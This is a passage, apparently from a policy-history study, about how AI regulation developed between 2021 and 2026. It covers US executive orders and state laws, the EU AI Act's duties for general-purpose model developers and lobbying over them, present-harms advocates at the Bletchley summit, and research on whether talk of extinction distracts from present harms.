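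Direct access to a president can therefore stop a proposal as quickly as advance one, though this delay lasted only twelve days. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) calls the order that Trump signed on 2 June his second administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, the government would get access to the most advanced models 30 days before release, instead of the 90 in an earlier draft, and little else of substance changed. Trump had dismantled Biden's system, but his order went further on access, since Biden's had required only information about such models. The next president can revoke Trump's order just as easily.

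### State laws and the federal bills

California law now uses the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's order, which is no longer in force. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same units as the order. Since January 2026, large developers of such models have had to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It requires more public disclosure than Biden's order did, but it does not require developers to give the federal government confidential reports on their training plans, as the order did.

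New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which describes these requirements, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law adds independent audits from 2028. A president cannot revoke these state laws by executive order, although Congress could override them and courts could strike them down.

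In early December 2026, Congress was discussing three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. None had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, much as Altman had suggested to senators in May 2023. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

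## The Future of Life Institute and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI have had binding duties in the EU since August 2025, whereas the US Congress was still discussing bills in December 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), best known for the pause letter, began asking for such duties in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. In 2023 it therefore had a proposal that officials had already heard and a bill to put it in, which most advocates lacked.

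### A law about uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission drafts EU laws, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have to agree on the text. The draft sorted AI systems by their use. A program that screens job applicants could face strict obligations, whereas a spam filter would not (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

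Under the draft AI Act, a small firm in Lisbon that built a screening program on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have had to show that the program was accurate and its data sound. But only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model. Researchers had found that GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence, a flaw that could pass into the screening program and every other product built on the model. FLI estimated in 2022 that one language model could support several hundred products, and Uuk now writes of thousands. OpenAI was best able to correct the flaw, but the draft gave it no duty to do so. A model with no particular use did not fit any of the Act's categories, a problem that Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

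The Future of Life Institute (FLI) raised the problem in its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, submitted to a public consultation and dated 4 August 2021. According to a reading note on the paper, FLI warned that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3". It wanted developers to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, instead of a few stated purposes. Other organisations made similar complaints in the consultation.

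### The Council before ChatGPT

The member state holding the Council's six-month rotating presidency drafts its compromise texts. Slovenia produced the first one on general-purpose AI in November 2021, and it was the opposite of what FLI wanted. According to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), selling a general-purpose system would not "as such, trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. Slovenia's progress report, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2021), added that whoever gave the system a specific purpose would count as its provider; that party would therefore have had to meet all the requirements.

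In March 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*, with draft legal text for a definition and three new articles, 4a to 4c. Under these articles, developers of general-purpose systems would have to fully meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and meet its other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems in an EU database, and undergo an assessment involving an outside body before selling them.

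The Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued mainly on economic grounds that the Act should cover the developers of general-purpose AI. In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), FLI borrowed an argument from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. If the Act exempted the developers, small European businesses would have to make somebody else's model comply, which might be too expensive or technically impossible. FLI noted that the developers were almost all large American or Chinese companies. Its examples of harm were bias, extremist content, leaked personal data and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. It did not mention extinction. This framing suited its audience, since a minister could support the proposal as a way to help local firms at the expense of foreign ones.

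France took over the chair in January 2022 and reversed Slovenia's approach. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that the French text of May deleted the exemption and imposed some duties on developers whose systems "may be used as high risk AI systems". France put these duties in new articles 4a to 4c, the same article numbers FLI had used two months earlier.

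The matching article numbers are some evidence that FLI influenced France, but FLI knew that France was thinking of moving the provision to article 4a and may have been following the French plan. FLI's definition certainly came from the Council. Its list of "generally applicable functions", from image and speech recognition to translation, matches the list in Slovenia's earlier text almost word for word. FLI also said that Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, had already proposed a version of its recommendation. FLI was close to the negotiations and had text ready at the right moment, but the surviving drafts are not enough to show that it changed France's mind.

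Under the next chair, the Czech Republic, some high-risk requirements would still apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted, studied the costs and written a further legal act on how to apply them, according to the Council of the EU's press release of 6 December, *Council of EU* (2022). ChatGPT had been released six days earlier but had not influenced these provisions, which had not changed since late September, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*.

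*The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, attributed the delay to lobbying by American technology companies. OpenAI had been among the companies arguing that the duties should depend on how customers used a model. By the end of 2022, FLI had helped get general-purpose AI onto the agenda, but the companies had avoided any definite obligation.

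### Parliament writes the duties into the law

ChatGPT was released before Parliament had settled its position. Members had planned a committee vote for 26 April 2023 but postponed it to reconsider, Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the work.

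In March they proposed treating any system that could write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities. FLI disliked the proposal for a different reason. According to The European Conservative, its policy director, Mark Brakel, said it was "not great to just put text-making systems on the high-risk list", because other general-purpose systems were dangerous too.

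Parliament dropped the idea and in June adopted separate duties for "foundation models", Stanford University's term for models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, developers would have to identify reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate content would also have to tell people that a machine had produced it and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

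Parliament's main contribution was to put the duties in the law itself, whereas the Council had left them for the Commission to define later. Benifei and Tudorache had to hold together a majority that included both Voss's party and members who wanted the high-risk label, and both groups could accept a shorter list of duties for all foundation models.

Benifei did not present the rules as protection against catastrophe, saying in July that "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios" (Vanham and Gordon, 2023, *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*). People worried about extinction and people worried about discrimination could support the same article, just as they could support testing. The AI Now Institute and other critics of the industry led a policy brief, with more than 50 signatories, which also insisted that the Act cover general-purpose AI (AI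 Now Institute, *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*).

### France, Germany and Italy object

By October 2023, negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission were considering an extra tier for "very capable" models, with regular checks by independent auditors. The Future Society, a nonprofit, estimated that the tier would include about ten developers. Microsoft wanted the rules to cover only this tier, while Google wanted negotiators to reject it.

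The most serious opposition came from inside the Council. At a technical meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Ten days later, Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) described a joint paper in which the three governments proposed codes of conduct, at first with no penalties for breaking them.

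Two start-ups, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had pressed for this change. Mistral, founded in May 2023, had only eighteen employees but had raised €105 million within four weeks. One of its advisers, the former French digital affairs minister Cédric O, helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs". He also wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Aleph Alpha had recently raised $500 million. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, officials from the three countries met industry representatives in October, and Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, afterwards called for "innovation-friendly regulation". *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that President Emmanuel Macron also lobbied openly for exemptions that would help Mistral.

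Cédric O fits the definition of a policy entrepreneur at least as well as anyone at FLI. He had a stake in the result and used his contacts and a proposal to block a policy, which Edri-Peer and colleagues also count as entrepreneurship. He could also counter FLI's best argument to European governments, that rules for model developers would fall on foreign companies. That was plausible in 2022, but by the autumn of 2023 France and Germany had developers of their own to protect.

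The resistance nearly cost the EU the whole Act, since elections to the European Parliament were due in June 2024 and a new Parliament might have had other priorities. Experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to warn against dropping foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). On the same day, Spain, which then chaired the Council, sent governments a draft that it described as containing "only very limited obligations". The draft is in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Negotiators were working from a noticeably different text eight days later, which is available as Open Future's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023):

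| Provision | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training above which the law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Number of business users as a test of a model's reach | 10,000 in the EU | Dropped |
| Model evaluation | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing, or red-teaming | Not required | Required for models with systemic risk |

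"Systemic risk" means risk from the most capable models that could spread widely and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations probably included GPT-4, while the 10^26 in President Biden's executive order would probably have left the strict tier empty at first. Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, and a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model trained with less computation or change the threshold as technology improves.

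The three institutions reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour negotiation (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The deal kept the 10^25 threshold. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it in May.

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, give the businesses that build on them the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open models have only the last two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk, open or closed, must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report incidents and maintain strong cybersecurity. Mistral and its allies had therefore won lighter rules for most open models but had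 failed to replace the law with a code of conduct.

### Who caused it

Uuk is FLI's head of European policy, and he writes in his author's note that he helped to shape these provisions. In his account, FLI and others spotted the gap in 2021, the Council started to fill it, and ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". The dates support most of this. But he calls Slovenia's text the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, without mentioning that the treatment was an exemption. He was more critical in June 2022, when Shrishak and Uuk (2022) complained in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* that the same text failed to address the harms.

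Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the original proposal at the Commission, gives a much less flattering account. In a 2025 interview summarised in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he said that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios". Silicon Continent, a blog critical of the Act, cites FLI's pause letter as part of this alarm and says lawmakers "bolted" the new section onto a nearly finished law. That is a fair description of the systemic-risk tier, which negotiators assembled in a few months, but member states had accepted the principle that developers of general-purpose AI should have duties before ChatGPT existed.

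Corporate Europe Observatory emphasises the companies' access. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings about AI in 2023 up to mid-October, of which 185 were with companies or trade associations and only about a tenth were with civil society groups. Senior Commission officials held 84 of their 97 meetings with industry. These figures measure only access, but some results fit the companies' requests. Microsoft had asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts, and the US government had suggested that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The December draft omits the independent auditors considered in October and leaves evaluation to the developer. But Google failed to stop the top tier, and the summary of training data survived although Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the copyright disclosures.

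The loss of independent assessment was also FLI's biggest defeat. It had asked for outside assessment in 2022 and again in July 2023, in its position for the final negotiations (Future of Life Institute, 2023). FLI did better on scope. Gstrein and colleagues note that it wanted "general-purpose AI" to cover foundation models and generative AI, and the final Act uses that one category. However, the Council had been using the term since 2021, so FLI was supporting the Council's term rather than introducing its own.

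The list of dangers in the December draft's preamble came from the companies' White House commitments of July 2023 rather than from FLI. It includes all five subjects from those commitments in the same order, from weapons to bias. The draft refers to "international approaches", and the list probably reached Brussels through a G7 code of conduct published in October. This is how self-copying, a danger ARC Evals had tested for in GPT-4, entered European law. FLI's papers of 2022 contained neither a computing threshold nor a separate tier for the most capable models.

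FLI's influence was probably greatest in the first half of 2022, when few people were working on rules for general-purpose AI and a nonprofit with draft articles could be useful to a presidency short of time. It helped establish that the law should bind developers of models as well as the businesses that use them. Parliament turned that principle into specific duties, and France, Germany and Italy limited them. If FLI had done nothing, ChatGPT would very likely have forced legislators to deal with general-purpose AI anyway, but they would have started later, perhaps with Slovenia's exemption as their starting point.

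### The rules in 2026

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Nearly a thousand companies, experts and organisations helped draft it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Large companies tried to weaken the code too. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. More than twenty developers have signed the code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act but must show in another way that they comply.

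The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The power to examine models partly makes up for the lack of independent assessors, since the Commission can check a developer's own evaluation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

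The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had more than 125 staff in July 2026 and planned to exceed 140. A panel of 60 independent scientists can alert it to systemic risks. These numbers are respectable for a new regulator, but the staff also include lawyers and economists. Uuk himself writes that the system will depend on "political willingness to enforce difficult decisions".

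The EU has weakened other parts of the Act. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect in late July 2026, days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and education from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys to August 2028. It also gave makers of generative systems already on the market more time to label their output, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

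The National Law Review reports that the amendments did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. They also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most products, such as chatbots, that developers build on their own models, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The rules for models were a late addition to the Commission's original proposal, which had covered only uses of AI. They were in force by the end of 2026, while a firm selling a program to screen job applicants had another year before most of its duties began.

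## Advocates whose priorities came second

In 2023, many researchers, unions and rights groups wanted governments to give priority to harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of work. Programs that screen job applicants were among the first things these present-harms advocates wanted regulated. Some had studied such harms for years before ChatGPT, had detailed proposals and attended the Bletchley summit. They competed for the same officials' attention at the same time as people who warned of catastrophe. They got much less of it in Britain, but did better in the US.

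### What they proposed

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had the most detailed plan for the UK. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, funds it, according to BusinessCloud's *UK’s AI regulation plan insufficient, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. In July 2023 the institute made 18 recommendations to the government and its AI taskforce in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). Several would have required legislation:

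| Recommendation | What ministers would have had to do |
|---|---|
| New rights for people affected by automated decisions, where existing law falls short | Change data protection or equality law |
| A duty on regulators to apply the government's five AI principles | Pass a law |
| Clearer liability, so that the companies best able to reduce a risk have a reason to do so | Pass a law, at a likely cost to developers |
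| Compulsory reports from developers of foundation models | Create a legal power to demand them |
| Much more money for regulators | Pay several separate bodies every year |
| An ombudsman to help people with complaints about AI | Pay for a pilot, which the institute thought would cost fairly little |

The government was moving in the opposite direction. Its data protection bill, then before Parliament, would have relaxed the rules on automated decisions. The bill lapsed at the 2024 election, but Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 loosened those rules too.

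In August, the American groups AI Now, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) published *Zero Trust AI Governance*. They wanted regulators to enforce existing laws immediately, legislators to set simple prohibitions, and companies to prove their systems were not harmful. Accountable Tech's *August 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) gives bans on facial recognition for mass surveillance and on fully automated hiring as examples of the prohibitions. FLI also wanted proof of safety, but only from developers of powerful systems.

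AI Now's other main interest was competition policy. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Myers West argues that a few firms control the cloud computing, data and labour needed to build AI on a large scale, and so decide how it develops. Kak (2023), AI Now's executive director, told a congressional hearing in October that governments should regulate these inputs separately, for instance by restricting what cloud companies can do. Myers West had been a senior adviser at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, so AI Now knew the agency best placed to act on its ideas.

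The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) was further from government. Timnit Gebru founded it in 2021 after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. FLI cited that paper in its pause letter, and Gebru and her co-authors objected. They published a reply asking for laws that would make companies document their training data and tell people when media was machine-made. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

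Trade unions had by far the most members. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) represented 48 British unions with 5.5 million members. But Sunak's Conservative government had passed a law restricting strikes in July 2023 and had little reason to seek their support. The TUC was also late with a concrete proposal, starting work on a bill about AI in employment that September and publishing the draft in April 2024, five months after the summit.

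### The letter to Sunak

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners complained to Sunak in an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the TUC, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories. The TUC coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group.

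The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on remote risks from systems built by the companies now trying to shape the rules. They described people losing their jobs because of an algorithm or being refused fair treatment on a loan because of their postcode. They asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm.

The October letter was a request for participation and contained no measure that Sunak could have announced at the summit. The statement on extinction contained none either, but its signatories included the heads of companies whose models the government wanted to test. The letter's signatories had nothing comparable to offer, and they wrote after the organisers had settled the guest list and the programme. According to Computer Weekly, Sunak had already said that people did not need to lose sleep over existential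 risks "right now", but that the summit should deal with them because the consequences would be so serious.

The letter came mostly from outsiders, but some present-harms advocates attended the summit, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League. The UK government's list of attending organisations includes neither DAIR nor any trade union. On the first day, twelve of the organisations and researchers at the summit signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They asked governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing at every stage of development and use, and give regulators power to punish companies.

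One of the twelve was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which also worked on extreme risks. The signatories warned against letting companies "mark their own homework", almost exactly the phrase Ian Hogarth had used to justify the taskforce. They agreed with Hogarth about outside testing but, unlike the government, wanted it to be compulsory and to cover ordinary systems where people used them.

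In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) made the same objection to the new testing agreement in front of ministers and company executives. She welcomed independent tests but called a voluntary consensus among companies "fragile", and asked what would happen to the systems people were already using.

### Why the proposals suited Britain badly

Present-harms advocates failed despite being prepared. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute had a fuller plan than the taskforce had for its own work. But much of the institute's plan needed new laws, which ministers had ruled out for the time being, while testing needed none.

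The proposals also involved far more of the government. A technology secretary could set up a taskforce within her own department, but to protect a job applicant from a biased program, she would have needed the information commissioner, the equality regulator and the ministers responsible for employment law. The institute pointed out that nobody comprehensively regulated recruitment. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* later found that many British regulators lacked the money, powers and expertise to deal with bias, privacy and misinformation.

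Liability and compulsory reporting would have imposed costs on the companies whose goodwill Sunak needed for access to their models, and AI Now's competition policy would have threatened their whole business. This explains more about why these proposals came second than the cost to the Treasury does. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared AI with aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where regulators receive tens of millions of pounds a year or more. Ministers had just found £100 million for the taskforce, so they could have afforded to start funding similar regulation for AI.

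The government's failure to set up the proposed ombudsman is harder to explain, because a pilot would have been cheap. An ombudsman would have produced a stream of complaints about systems that ministers wanted businesses and public services to adopt. It also would not have improved Britain's standing abroad, whereas the taskforce gave Sunak something to show other governments.

Ministers' reluctance to legislate also cannot fully explain why the present-harms agenda came second. Labour was willing to legislate, but when it began drafting an AI bill, it aimed the bill at the public-safety risks of frontier models, according to the Tony Blair Institute.

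### What they did obtain

These advocates had more success in Washington. CyberScoop reported that shortly before President Biden issued his executive order, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other groups asked the White House to build its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* into the text. The order's principles on civil rights, workers and consumers met part of this request. Kak also pointed to gains on competition. The order asked the FTC to consider new rules to keep AI markets fair, and the White House budget office told agencies to consider competition when they bought AI.

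Both governments faced the same technology, so the difference must be mainly political. Biden, unlike Sunak, was allied with unions and civil rights groups. An executive order could also instruct dozens of agencies at once, which overcame the problem of divided responsibility. The gains disappeared when Trump revoked the order, though the testing institute survived.

The Bletchley summit discussed the advocates' concerns and its declaration mentioned them, but the countries made joint plans only for frontier AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked in July and again in September for a broader definition of safety, and in October the organisers added a discussion of AI's effects on society to the programme. The declaration covered bias, privacy and fairness, and City A.M.'s *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan should be citizen engagement* quotes its warning about risks in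 "domains of daily life". The British Foreign Policy Group's *AI Safety Summit a new era for global tech governance* (2023) is therefore wrong to call present threats "conspicuous by their absence" from the text. The advocates share the credit for the wording on bias with the US government, which also wanted a broad definition of safety.

The AI Now Institute has since turned to a wider public. In *A Roadmap for Action*, it urges advocates to connect AI with economic populism and with problems people face in their own lives. *Trump's artificial intelligence action plan is already stirring debate* reports that the institute then helped organise a coalition statement against the plan, on the grounds that AI was pushing down wages and harming the environment. The economic focus looks sensible, given how well messages about jobs did in the 2025 American survey.

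### Government by experts

Some academics object mainly to how few people chose which risks to prioritise. Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix?*, studied the summit alongside work on generative AI by the G7 and the OECD. She found that a few rich countries dominated all of this work, and that officials treated AI as a set of risks to manage and rarely asked what it was for. Few of the millions of people using the technology had any part in governing it.

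In *Governance fix for generative AI?*, Ulnicane argues that governments treated rules for AI as something experts could design quickly without public debate. Her term "governance fix" adapts an older criticism, that engineers offer a "technological fix" for a social problem because it is quick and avoids politics. She would rather have the public help decide the technology's purpose and direction.

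Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues focus on power. They write that officials in 2023 spoke of a turning point in history, but that this "inflationary rhetoric" produced only voluntary promises, non-binding codes and light-touch institutes. They also think discussion of pre-deployment testing crowded out the question of who decides how companies develop AI and who benefits. Leslie and Perini add that a few companies controlled the necessary data, computing power and skills, and so had disproportionate influence over how fast and in what direction AI developed.

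The claim that a sense of crisis changed policy is well supported. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concludes that the British government shifted its approach in response to a perceived threat to humanity, and the taskforce's change of purpose fits this conclusion. Urgency also favours people who can start immediately, and in 2023 those people were mostly from the companies and a few nonprofits.

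It is less clear that more participation would have produced a different policy. In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey (2024) reflect on their own part in British and Canadian consultations and are ambivalent about the role of experts like themselves. The EU consulted far more widely on its AI Act than Britain did on the summit, but companies still had most of the meetings. The public would need some power over the decision as well as an invitation to comment on it. Ulnicane and Leslie's group both want this, but neither a taskforce nor a two-day summit could have provided it.

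### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many present-harms advocates went further and argued that warnings of extinction drew attention away from the harms they cared about. *Nature* supported them in June 2023 with an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the resentment behind this argument. Researchers on bias and fairness felt that the camp warning of extinction was better at recruiting students, placing sympathetic people in influential jobs and getting governments to adopt its view, though some in that camp deny having more resources.

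Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to one factual disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will see any time spent on it as wasted. The two camps also agree on a good deal, including support for regulation and distrust of the companies' promises.

Evidence that interest in extinction rose while present harms continued is not enough to show that talk of extinction distracted from those harms. Critics also blame such talk for the surge of investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. The paper accepts that warnings could distract if they were very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms.

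Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They assigned people to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

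Participants then rated various outcomes. The first study asked whether AI could cause them, the second how likely and how serious they were, and the third asked all of these questions. If the critics were right, people who had read about catastrophe should have rated immediate harms lower. The table shows the estimated effect of the catastrophe headlines on those ratings:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
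|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happened (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, only the increase of 0.18 in Study 1 was statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what the critics would predict. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 fits the critics' prediction, but it narrowly missed significance and did not recur in Study 3, which was larger. The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but participants in Study 3 still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

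The article's title slightly overstates these results, which show no consistent sign of distraction but do not rule out a small effect. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for months of news coverage, and many participants had probably already seen such coverage in 2023.

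The experiments' main limitation for policy is that participants could rate every danger highly. Ministers have limited time and money, so giving more to one problem can leave less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

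The British record contains some evidence of such competition. One of the summit's four roundtables on risk covered AI's effects on society, and the government closed its data ethics board while the taskforce was growing. However, without the fear of catastrophe there would probably have been no summit to compete over. Ministers had also ruled out new legislation before the statement on extinction appeared, so talk of extinction did not cause their refusal to legislate. It may have made the refusal easier to maintain, because ministers could point to the taskforce and the summit when critics accused them of doing nothing about AI.

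## What the cases share, where they differ and how much the entrepreneurs caused

By the end of 2023, people who wanted governments to test AI models had obtained much of what they asked for, but those who wanted governments to halt, license or penalise developers had obtained very little outside the EU.

| Case | Ready before ChatGPT | Main resource | Framing | Opening used | Result by December 2023 | Late 2026 |
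|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (FLI), pause letter | No plan for verifying a pause | Famous signatories | Reckless race | GPT-4's release | No pause | No government has imposed one |
| Center for AI Safety, one-sentence statement | No proposal | Signatories' reputations | Extinction | Alarm of May 2023 | Sunak and von der Leyen repeated it | Led to no measure of its own |
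| Hinton and Bengio | Little | Scientific standing | Loss of control | ChatGPT, then the summit | Bengio led an official report | Reports continue without US endorsement |
| ARC Evals | Early tests | Skill and access to GPT-4 | Dangerous capabilities | GPT-4's release | Testing in official texts | Common but mostly voluntary |
| Donor-funded nonprofits | Trained specialists | Money and staff | Catastrophic risk | Governments' lack of experts | Advisers in London and Washington | Active, with well-funded opponents |
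| Company heads | Warnings, few detailed plans | Models and access to leaders | Future systems | Hearings and private meetings | Voluntary promises, no licences | OpenAI proposes limits on capability |
| UK taskforce advisers | No taskforce plan | Expertise and access to Sunak | National security | £100 million already announced | AI Safety Institute | Survives under a new name |
| Bletchley organisers | No summit plan | Contacts with companies and states | Misuse and loss of control | Sunak's wish to lead | Declaration and testing statement | Summits have other priorities |
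| White House officials | Chip controls, civil rights blueprint | Government posts | Security and civil rights | Biden's interest | Executive order | Trump revoked it; institute survives |
| FLI in Brussels | Draft legal articles | Legal drafting | Fairness to small firms | A bill under negotiation | Deal on duties for developers | Duties in force |
| Present-harms advocates | Years of research | Research and union members | Discrimination and work | Biden's alliances | Parts of the US order | Lost most US gains |

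### Resources, timing and framing

FLI's two campaigns had opposite results, though it ran both with much the same money and contacts. Its draft articles of 2022 fitted into a bill that governments were already negotiating, and gave European ministers an economic reason to support them. In its far more famous pause letter of 2023, FLI asked companies to stop work that no official had clear authority to stop. Fame and money therefore explain the results less than whether officials could use what the campaigners offered.

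Access was valuable for the same reason. Hinton could reach almost anyone in government but had no policy to recommend. Altman had a proposal, but only Congress could enact it. The advisers in London could reach the prime minister with a plan that he could start on his own authority. Trade unions had no comparable access under a Conservative government.

Funding had most of its effect before 2023, when it paid people to learn a subject that few officials yet cared about. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how web forums, career advice and forecasting helped to join overlapping groups of effective altruists, longtermists and existential risk researchers into one community. By 2023 its members had a common vocabulary and many had worked together. This helped them organise quickly, but it also made agreement among a nonprofit researcher, a government adviser and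 a company's safety team weaker evidence than it looked.

Early preparation mattered most in Brussels, where a law needs agreed text. In London and Washington, where a leader could act without a vote, officials improvised successfully by borrowing from existing work. The British taskforce combined the kind of testing ARC did with the structure of the vaccine taskforce, and Biden's order resembled earlier proposals from RAND.

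The amount of preparation behind a policy is a poor predictor of whether it survived. The EU's rules rest on a statute, whereas Trump could revoke Biden's order on his own. Keir Starmer could have closed the British institute about as easily, but he kept it because it was useful. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the UK started the summits, the network of institutes and the scientific report, and that other countries then helped run them. That gave each project supporters who did not depend on a British prime minister.

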